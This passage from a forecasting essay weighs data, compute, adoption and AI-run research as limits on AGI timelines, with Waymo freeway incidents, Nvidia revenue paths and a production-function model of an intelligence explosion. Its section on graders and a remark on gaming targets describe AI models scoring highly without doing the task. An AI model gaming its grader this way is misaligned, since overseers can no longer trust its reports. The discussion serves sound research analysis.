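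These totals overstate the gap because trillions of tokens also give a frontier model some knowledge of nearly every profession and language, which no person gets from 200 million words. Comparisons on a single skill are fairer, but the gap is still large. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that small models needed about 300 billion tokens to score 74–81% on a test of English grammar where guessing scores about 50%. A 13-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million words, three to four orders of magnitude fewer. This comparison is only illustrative, because children also see, touch and talk with the people around them. For driving, Patel counts a teenager's 20 hours of practice plus all 16 years of earlier experience, and still gets three or four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

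Children also become better learners as they grow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary records for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. His model treats each word as a bucket that receives a drop whenever the child hears the word. In this model

odds that a child can say a given word ∝ t<sup>κ</sup>

where t is the child's age. If every drop were the same size, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates of κ run from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550, so later drops must count for far more than early ones. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and their κ stayed around 1.

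He relied on parents' reports and a fitted curve, so his results don't explain why children speed up. He suggests that they process speech faster as they get older and use words they know to work out new ones. Larger models can learn from examples in a prompt, but Frank notes that this ability usually appears only after training on vastly more data than a child receives. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) finds a similar difference in how well models and children learn which noun a pronoun can refer to. Models level off at about 75% even after 100 million words, while children reach 90% by age six.

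People who find Patel's comparison unfair often say that evolution did our training for us. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning than the knowledge itself. Others object that he omits what people see and hear, which might be worth 100 billion tokens by adulthood. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens would then have had only 1,000 times as much data as a person. But people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent, so most of this sensory data can't be essential.

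The objection that matters most for the compute argument is that today's models are too small. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of a frontier model, and bigger models do learn more from the same data. The Chinchilla study, which DeepMind published in 2022, fitted this formula to language models:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

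L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. A and B are constants. When developers divide a fixed amount of compute between N and D in the best way, the parameter term ends up β/α times as large as the data term. If they then made the model infinitely large, the parameter term would vanish. They could cut the data until the data term alone was as large as the two terms had been together, which reduces the data needed by a factor of

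(1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

With the study's values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. So even unlimited parameters would close only about one order of magnitude of the gap, which he puts at three to six. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula describes one way of training, so it doesn't rule out that someone will invent a better one.

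### Experts as a source of data

Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from examples that experts write for particular skills. Patel points to job adverts from the companies that recruit these experts. One is for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and others are for lawyers to write realistic securities filings or consultants to write market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Someone with an ordinary education doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, so Patel doesn't think evolution can explain this part of the gap in sample efficiency between humans and AI.

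Mercor, one of the largest of these companies, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"; 茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of this came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts and that more than 800 US occupations each include work on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. Foody is promoting his company, but his claims give a sense of how much work the data doesn't cover.

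*Feeding the Machine*, in The Verge, gives rough estimates from investors and insiders that laboratories spent over $10 billion on data in 2025. This is hard to compare with spending on compute. Daniel Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated in 2025 that expert data cost more than the marginal compute for training a model. But the final training run is only a small part of a laboratory's compute spending, which in total is several times its data spending. Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, expects laboratories to have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data by the time they have spent trillions on compute. The Information is less confident in the data vendors' prospects, because laboratories can easily switch between them.

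Patel also infers that data must be driving most of the progress, because open models catch up so quickly. Epoch AI found that they trail the best closed models by about four months. A competitor can train on answers from a leading model's public service, but can't copy its architecture or training settings that way. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if data weren't the main driver.

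This is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Methods also spread quickly, as the methods behind reasoning models did. A leading model's answers reflect everything that went into making it, including compute, so a competitor's gains from copying them don't show that data made the leader good. Followers may also get some of their data from other sources. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to sell to Chinese model developers.

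### Turning compute into data

Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to generate data. The model attempts a task many times and trains on the attempts that a grader, usually a program, scores highest. Each success is a new example that no person had to write, and the developer can produce more by using more compute.

Games suit this method best because the rules determine the result of every match. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. TypeSafe AI points out that in games the right task is obvious and self-play supplies endless data, while developers in other fields must choose the task and find the data. Computers can also score work in mathematics, by comparing answers or checking proofs, and in programming, by running tests. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to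 turn GPT-4o into o1, the largest gains came in areas with checkable answers.

The method needs at least an occasional success. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, explain why. Training compares a group of attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all get the same score. If each attempt passes with probability q and a group has G attempts, then

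chance of learning nothing = q<sup>G</sup> + (1 − q)<sup>G</sup>

With eight attempts and a 5% pass rate, the chance that every attempt fails is 66%. More attempts lower that chance but cost more money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50. The table uses this price and groups of 64 attempts.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that all 64 fail | Average compute cost per success |
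|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | $75 |
| 2% | 27% | $375 |
| 0.1% | 94% | $7,500 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | $7.5 million |

Enough compute can therefore produce a success on any task that the model has some chance of passing, but the amount needed rises in proportion to the difficulty. If the model has no chance of passing, no amount of compute is enough. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more compute-efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, which would lower the prices in the table, though it has little data on this.

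Developers can often avoid the largest sample requirements. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, and several wanted tasks that the model already passes at least 2–3% of the time. One recommended mixing tasks of different difficulty, because a model that learns the easier ones may start to pass some it had always failed. Mehta and colleagues instead gave partial credit, scoring an attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements at 0.25. Their method needs experts who can break a task into requirements, so it substitutes human knowledge for compute.

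The grader also has to be right. Barber and Denain's interviewees were most worried about models that get a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the solution in a later version of the same code. Writing a task and its grader typically costs $200–2,000. Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task over several training runs, so a bad grader can waste more money than it cost. Mechanize sells such tasks and has an interest in this conclusion. But its estimate is also a reason not to treat data as just another form of compute, since extra compute spent on a bad grader makes the model better at the wrong thing.

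### What carries over from checkable tasks

If skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to everything else, developers wouldn't need a grader for every kind of work. Two experiments from 2026 provide mixed evidence on whether they do.

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, another data company, trained an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts, using only about 14,000 attempts. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On one, which asks for complete systems that can take a person up to 400 hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1 before training, though no training task was nearly as long. On another benchmark, the median failed attempt before training already passed 86% of the checks. The trained model more often met every requirement and tested its own work properly, so it seems to have learned how to finish a job rather than new facts about programming.

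That is evidence against Patel's view that developers must add skills one at a time. In an earlier experiment by the same group, training a model only on office work raised its coding score from 20.5% to 26.3%. But Surge AI sells this kind of training data, and all six benchmarks in the newer study have automatic checks.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gains extend to tasks that no program can check. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies trained on competition mathematics, and a program checked their final answers. Others trained on open-ended chat requests, and a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences, scored their answers.

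Training a model on mathematics raised its win rate on open-ended requests, as judged by another AI, from 4% to 30%, so some of the skill carried over. Training on chat raised it to 61%. A model that had practised on 46 times as many checkable problems also reached only 30%, which suggests that more of the same practice wouldn't have closed the gap. Skills carried over much better from chat to mathematics. On a mathematics test, the copy trained on chat scored 79.2% and the copy trained on mathematics scored 79.8%.

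The models are small, and the AI judge may share some biases with the reward model. Still, the experiment shows how compute and human data combine. People had to supply the preferences, but once the reward model had learned from them, it could score any number of new answers. However, a reward model can teach only what its human judges could recognise, and for much professional work nobody can tell whether an answer is good by reading it.

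### Data that compute can't buy

In July 2026 the AI news site Transformer set out the case that data will slow progress, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for frontier developers, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Red teamers are people skilled at attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. McIntyre added that developers who rush the process will "just produce slop". Models can't easily fill the gap, because a model that doesn't understand a messy workplace can't produce realistic data about it.

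Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that even AI research involves many skills that people learn only through experience, such as judging which experiment is worth running. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would first need months of recordings, their first attempt to train on them would fail, and such delays would add up to several years.

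In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that the necessary data doesn't exist for most jobs, because the available text describes the work without recording how anyone did it. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. He also doubts that simulations can help with work that depends on customers and rivals, because nobody knows what they will choose until they choose it.

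The table below sorts data by what developers need besides compute.

| Kind of data | What compute supplies | What else developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | Endless matches with exact scores | The rules |
| Mathematics and code | Many attempts, plus some new problems | Good problems and reliable checks |
| Conversation and general writing | Many attempts | People's preferences between answers |
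| Professional work on a computer | Practice in copies of real software | Experts to write tasks and marking schemes |
| Work that nobody has recorded | Little at first | Recordings, or access to workplaces |
| Results that take years to appear | Guesses from simulations | Time |

The reply that a data limit is really a compute limit works for the first two rows and partly for the next two. For professional work on a computer, a made-up example shows roughly how much humans might have to contribute. Suppose each of Foody's 800 occupations needed 100,000 tasks, and each task cost $1,000 and took an expert ten hours. The 80 million tasks would cost $80 billion, around a ninth of what the largest cloud companies expected to spend on capital projects in 2026, and 400,000 experts could write them in a year. Data would then be a large expense but probably not a reason to expect a ten-year wait,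 although Barber and Denain's interviewees found that checking the experts' work was harder than finding experts. If skills carried over so badly that each occupation needed ten million tasks, the cost would be $8 trillion, and data would be a very good reason to expect a long wait.

Patel himself points out that low sample efficiency need not stop AI from doing ordinary office work. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer wouldn't be worth training, but a company can afford to train a model that way because it can spread the cost over billions of uses. This works for common tasks, but Patel doubts it works for jobs that regularly present problems unlike any in the training data.

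The last two rows of the table are harder for a defender of the compute argument to answer. A thousand copies of a model can run a thousand simulated companies at once, but if a real decision takes five years to show results, no number of copies can shorten that wait. However, Reed's argument is about superintelligence, which has to be better than people. AGI needs only to match them, and people learn to manage a company by generalising from a few years of experience, without watching hundreds of companies for decades. A model as sample-efficient as a person could do the same, so waiting for results is a reason for a long AGI forecast only while models learn much less efficiently than people.

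Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought relies on this point in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the same method can train networks to master both games. He therefore expects that AI researchers in a data centre could use digital tasks to develop a much more sample-efficient method, which would also work in offices and factories. If a thousand people in each job then recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job.

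Reed doubts that AI could judge a new learning method without real problems to test it on. Davidson answers that developers can test it on very different digital tasks and a few real ones, which is more than evolution did to prepare people for modern work. That seems reasonable if the method exists, but nobody has found it. If Davidson is right, how long data remains a limit depends on how soon people or AI systems find that method. Compute would help them run experiments, but it wouldn't guarantee success by any particular date.

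Davidson concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how well reinforcement learning carries over to new tasks. Once that research is automated, he would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. He then expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year, though he is less sure that companies will share the records it would learn from. Many companies see that data as their main advantage over competitors, and AI vendors currently win their business by promising never to train on it.

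## Integration into work and the economy as a limit

Companies that keep their records to themselves can delay the use of AI even after it can do their work. A forecast can therefore be about when AI could do a job or when it will do that job at scale. The gap between these dates is the time needed for diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms and the economy. Some well-known long forecasts are about use at scale, so they are weaker evidence for a late AGI than they seem.

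In April 2025, Ege Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was around 2045. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median for US economic growth above 5% a year, which presumably requires widespread use of AGI, was 2055–2060. He estimated the 2045 date from what customers would pay for AI, so it too is mostly a forecast of AI use.

### Erdil's case for a multi-decade wait

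Erdil made his case in a newsletter for Epoch AI, where he then worked. He pointed out that people who expect AGI soon are usually extrapolating a general sense that AI is getting more impressive, and that nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do all remote work. He thought revenue was a more reliable trend to extrapolate.

Erdil estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation of remote work. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

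He then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI runs on. Nvidia (2025) had just reported $39.3 billion for the quarter to January 2025, or $157 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow 127-fold, or double seven times, to reach $20 trillion. At the average growth rate of recent years, that would take seven or eight years.

Erdil expected growth to slow. Since early 2023, Nvidia had added about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. At that pace, seven doublings would take about 250 years, which he considered far too pessimistic. He preferred a path between this linear growth and a constant growth rate, in which the rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the seventh takes eight and a half years, and all seven take about 26. If the first takes nine months, all seven take about 20 years.

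Erdil's precedent was the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom boom ended, growth slowed tenfold, and revenue has doubled at most twice since then, after inflation. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development without more compute and data. He gave full automation of remote work within ten years about a 30% chance, since constant growth would be enough to produce it.

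### Revenue in 2026

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, an annual rate of $463 billion. The table compares this with each of Erdil's paths, starting from January 2025. The middle row assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Path | Annualised revenue, October 2026 | Reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Adds $20 billion a quarter | $300 billion | 2270s |
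| Growth falls 30% with each doubling | $470 billion | 2051 |
| Constant growth | $450–530 billion | 2032–2033 |
| Actual | $463 billion | |

The new figure rules out the straight line but can't distinguish between the other two paths, which have barely diverged. The growth rate is more informative. On the slowing path, Nvidia's revenue would have grown about 70% over the last year, but it grew 103%, up from 78% in the year to January 2025. So far there is no sign of the slowdown that Erdil's late date depends on.

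Nvidia's revenue is also an imperfect measure, because it records what companies spend on AI in the hope of earning it back. Customers' payments to AI developers are closer to what Erdil wanted to know, and they have grown faster. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026).

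By the end of October, Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI was telling investors that its own was $50 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* explains that the two figures can't strictly be added together, because Anthropic counts the full price of some sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its share of certain sales through partners.

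There are signs that AI revenue growth is slowing. At one point in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%, according to Wiblin. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. But growing 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, and OpenAI's growth picked up over the same period.

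Faster growth so far would bring Erdil's date forward, but his timeline would still be long. If the slowdown starts only now, Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in 2040, assuming its first doubling takes one year. The developers' combined revenue, currently about $130 billion, would reach that level in early 2041, assuming a first doubling of six months. Both dates are very close to the median of 2040 that Erdil gave Patel in 2026, though he may have reached it another way. With no slowdown, the dates are 2032 and 2030, respectively. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about whether growth will slow, and two more years of data haven't settled that.

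The $20 trillion threshold is also open to question because it assumes that customers would pay as much for AI's work as they now pay for people's. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and Nvidia would reach it by mid-2029 even on the slowing path.

### Tasks that are easy for people

Erdil bases his view that AI won't be so cheap on Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution had a very long time to make the brain efficient at seeing, moving and adapting to change, and almost none to make it good at arithmetic. Erdil estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at researching a question on the web. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took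 on more ordinary work.

In early 2025, the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each AI chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100. That is roughly the world's economic output per person, and it hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared. The figure has probably risen since then, because the developers' revenue has grown at least fourfold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. Erdil hadn't expected a dramatic rise before AI automated much of the economy.

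If AI is initially no more efficient than a brain, running enough AI to replace all remote workers takes a lot of hardware. Erdil assumed that a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or about 10<sup>25</sup> for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, some 2,000 times less. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match all human brains in about 2033. Remote workers are only part of humanity, so the hardware for their jobs would exist sooner.

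This part of Erdil's case rests on a shortage of compute for running AI at scale. Developers could train an AI able to do any remote job well before they have enough chips for it to do every remote job.

### The march of nines

Another reason for slow adoption is that a system that usually works may still not be good enough to use. Andrej Karpathy based his estimate of a decade partly on his five years leading self-driving at Tesla. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress in reliability is "a march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and getting from there to 99% takes as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%.

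The nines matter because real jobs have many steps. If an AI succeeds at each step with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, then

chance of finishing n steps = p<sup>n</sup>

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time. Adding a nine, to reach 99.9%, raises that to 90%. Each nine also lets the AI do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success, as the diagonals of the table show. If nines came at a steady rate, the time horizon would grow exponentially. The time horizon METR measured doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which implies a tenfold rise about every 23 months. Karpathy thought Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there,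 or one every 20 to 30 months. The similar rates may be a coincidence, but they suggest that his pessimism and METR's steep curve can describe much the same progress.

Karpathy and Patel drew different conclusions from self-driving. Patel mentioned an estimate that a person makes a driving mistake about every 400,000 miles, which is between five and six nines if each mile counts as a step. At Karpathy's pace, a car that fails every ten miles would need about eight to twelve years to reach that rate, with no new invention along the way. Patel replied that self-driving teams had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply. Moving an AI into a new line of work might then be like moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that language models supplied that much, and added that software can also fail severely, for example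 by leaking millions of people's personal details.

The formula underestimates the reliability of systems that can notice and fix their own mistakes. If an AI with a 99% success rate catches nine in ten of its errors in time, its effective rate is 99.9%, equivalent to gaining a nine. This works well in programming, where tests reveal errors that can be fixed before release, but less well where a mistake takes effect immediately. Karpathy's rule is also about the effort each nine takes, so developers can reach it sooner by adding people and compute.

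### Waymo on the freeway

Karpathy rode in an early Waymo car around 2014, and the drive was essentially perfect. Twelve years later, Waymo's cars are by most measures safer drivers than people. They had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

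An independent study supports this. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Some of the difference may come from where the cars drive, since half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

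Both comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025, a goal since Google started the project in 2009. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov as calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". At the same event, an engineering director said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

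In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars failed to recognise construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. On 5 November, after it had made corrections, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them but kept its cars running on city streets, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo's spokesperson said the construction-zone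 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

A good average did not protect Waymo because its mistakes are concentrated in unusual situations and shared by the whole fleet. A person who drives into a road closure affects one car, but Waymo's cars run the same software, and three of them made the same mistake at one closure. The economist Joshua Gans describes a similar problem with language models in a 2026 paper summarised by Econlib. In his model, scaling shrinks the average gap between the things an AI gets right, but some gaps stay large. A randomly chosen question is more likely to fall into a large gap than a small one, just as a passenger who arrives at random is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses. Users therefore meet more errors than they would expect from benchmark scores, and firms have to pay for oversight and their own tests, which slows adoption.

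Waymo is only partly a case of slow integration. The department wants evidence that the cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond properly, which they have so far been unable to do. Still, nobody discovered how serious this weakness was until the cars were driving passengers on freeways, so using them at scale was part of learning what they could do.

### Whether the lesson applies inside organisations

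Most workplaces lack the agreed rules that driving has. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, asked what the bitter lesson means for workplaces in "The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can", published in July 2025 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He describes a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams that mapped how their own companies worked. The teams found processes whose output nobody used, duplicated work, and unofficial ways of getting things done. One chief executive put his head on the table when he saw the map. The "garbage can" is an old theory of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers mix haphazardly and decisions result when these happen to come together.

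If an AI must understand how a company really works before it can help, adoption will be slow, because someone has to write that down. Mollick suggests that this assumption may repeat the mistake of the chess programmers. He compared two agents, Manus and ChatGPT agent. The start-up behind Manus had given it hundreds of lines of handwritten instructions, including how to draw up a to-do list, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent by reinforcement learning on the quality of its results. Mollick asked each for a chart of the best human and computer chess ratings over time. Both produced one, but ChatGPT agent found better sources, and its spreadsheet worked while the one from Manus had errors.

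One request is weak evidence, and Mollick didn't claim that ChatGPT agent was already better. He expected it to improve faster because it needs only more chips and examples. By analogy, a company could define a good sales report and let AI work out how to produce one within a messy organisation. He left open whether organisations are like chess or "something fundamentally messier".

In his reply, *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Drew Breunig questions whether companies can define quality. Most organisations he has seen struggle to state their objectives clearly or cannot do so at all. When organisations set numerical targets, people game them, and an agent trained on the same targets would presumably do so too. A reader of Mollick's essay who advises non-profits adds that a meeting with no visible output may hold a team together, so an agent that saw only outputs might cut it.

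Breunig also offers a counterexample from chess. Stockfish, the strongest program since 2020, overtook the self-taught program Leela by adding a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's to its own efficient search. This is a good reason not to assume that the biggest network wins. It's weaker evidence against Sutton, because Stockfish uses both of his general methods, search and learning, and improved when the learned network replaced human judgements about positions.

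Breunig's point about goals has held up better, since progress has been fastest on tasks with easily checked results, as he would expect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software jobs that take people years, provided the results are easy and cheap to check and the jobs don't need many new ideas.

But a company doesn't need a written definition of quality if its staff can tell which of two reports is better. Training on preferences turns such judgements into a goal, as it did for ordinary conversation. This doesn't work when nobody can judge quality at the time, as with a reorganisation that might damage trust. New employees, though, learn their way around organisations that can't state their goals by asking colleagues, noticing what annoys people, and remembering it. Unstated goals are a serious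 obstacle to an AI that has to train on a score, but much less of one to an AI that learns as an employee does.

### When slow adoption delays AGI itself

An AI that can't cope with a workplace because it can't learn on the job or fails too often is not yet AGI, so those problems delay the arrival of AGI itself. Waiting for a regulator, a signed contract or a cautious manager delays only the date at which AI does the work at scale.

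Patel thinks this second kind of delay would be short. He compared AGI to highly skilled immigrants, who find jobs or start companies without anyone planning how to fit them into the economy, and said hundreds of millions of such minds would integrate themselves. Karpathy objected that this presupposes a sudden jump to fully flexible workers, and he can't find such a jump in any historical statistics. He expects AI to do some things and fail at others, and society to absorb it gradually. If he is right, much of the diffusion will happen before AGI exists, so diffusion is more likely to affect when AGI arrives.

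Integration into the economy can limit AI progress through revenue, because developers fund training with money from customers and from investors who expect future customer spending. Anthropic has made $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that cost by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. That is more than $100 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of almost $40 billion for compute in the third quarter. If firms stopped adopting AI now, Anthropic couldn't keep paying for this for long.

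How much slow adoption matters depends on the size of the compute gap. If AGI needs only the compute that developers have already arranged for the next three years, slow adoption would hardly delay it unless investors panicked. If the gap is a millionfold or more, spending must keep multiplying into the 2030s, and only widespread use could pay for that. Slow adoption would then delay AGI by causing the shortage of compute that the compute argument requires.

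Erdil expects the reverse effect to be strong as well. Once AI has automated much of the economy, its output can pay for more chips, factories and research. He didn't expect progress to accelerate much before then. But developers' revenue has grown quickly while AI has automated only a small part of the economy, and that growth has paid for more compute.

Using AI also produces data, but less reliably. Waymo owns its cars, so it can learn from every road closure they mishandle. But when customers forbid AI vendors to train on their records, even very fast adoption can add little to developers' data.

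## Whether AI research by AI removes the research bottleneck

AI companies can use AI on their own research without waiting for customers. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Bloomberg's Ghaffary reports Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year. In August more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

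If AIs take over the rest of the work, problems that might take people ten years, such as continual learning, could take far less time. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If compute for experiments limits research, a company could add a million AI researchers and gain little, and a long AGI forecast would depend on compute after all.

### Researchers and chips as inputs

How much extra researchers achieve depends on how well they can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with the following production function:

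Y = (αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is research output, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three start at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ falls, each becomes less useful without more of the other, until output depends only on whichever is scarcer, as with left and right shoes. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 exactly when ρ is negative.

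Suppose α is 0.5 and a company gets ten times as much research labour with the same compute. As ρ approaches 0, the function becomes K<sup>0.5</sup> × L<sup>0.5</sup>, and output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2×. At ρ = −1, the bracket equals 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so output is 1/0.55, or about 1.8×. Adding more labour brings the second term closer to zero, but the first stays at 0.5, so output can never exceed 2×.

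| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | None |
| Near 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.3× | 3.8× | 4× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2.0× | 2× |

The rows differ much less at 10× than at 1,000×, so a company that has only begun to use AI researchers could see nearly the same speed-up with an eventual limit of 32× as with no limit. The limit also rises in proportion to K, so doubling a company's experiment compute doubles the maximum speed-up its AI researchers can achieve.

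### When progress would feed on itself

A software-only intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop in which better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms faster. Let r be the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, which is λ/β in the compute-slowdown model. If labour were the only input and each doubling of efficiency doubled the AI workforce, progress would accelerate if r were above 1, while each round of improvement would add less than the one before if r were below 1.

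When compute is fixed, only the labour half of the production function gets this feedback. The condition becomes

r × labour's share > 1

where labour's share is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%. With α = 0.5 and ρ near 0, the share stays at one half, so an explosion needs r above 2. With a negative ρ, the share shrinks as labour grows. At ρ = −1 it falls from 50% to 9% by the time labour has grown tenfold.

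For example, if r is 3, progress accelerates until labour's share drops to a third. That happens after a 2-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency at ρ = −1, a 32-fold gain at ρ = −0.2, and a gain of about 1,000-fold at ρ = −0.1. At the earlier rate of 3.5× a year, a 32-fold gain is less than three years of ordinary progress, and it would close one and a half of the six orders of magnitude in a millionfold compute gap. An explosion that soon ran short of compute could therefore bring AGI forward by a few years without reaching it.

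Researchers disagree about whether r is high enough. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates continuous growth rates of 1.3 a year for experiment compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. It gives compute two-thirds of the weight, so the combined input grows at 1.15 a year and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Multiplying r by labour's one-third share gives 0.32, so the feedback would have to be about three times as strong to run away.

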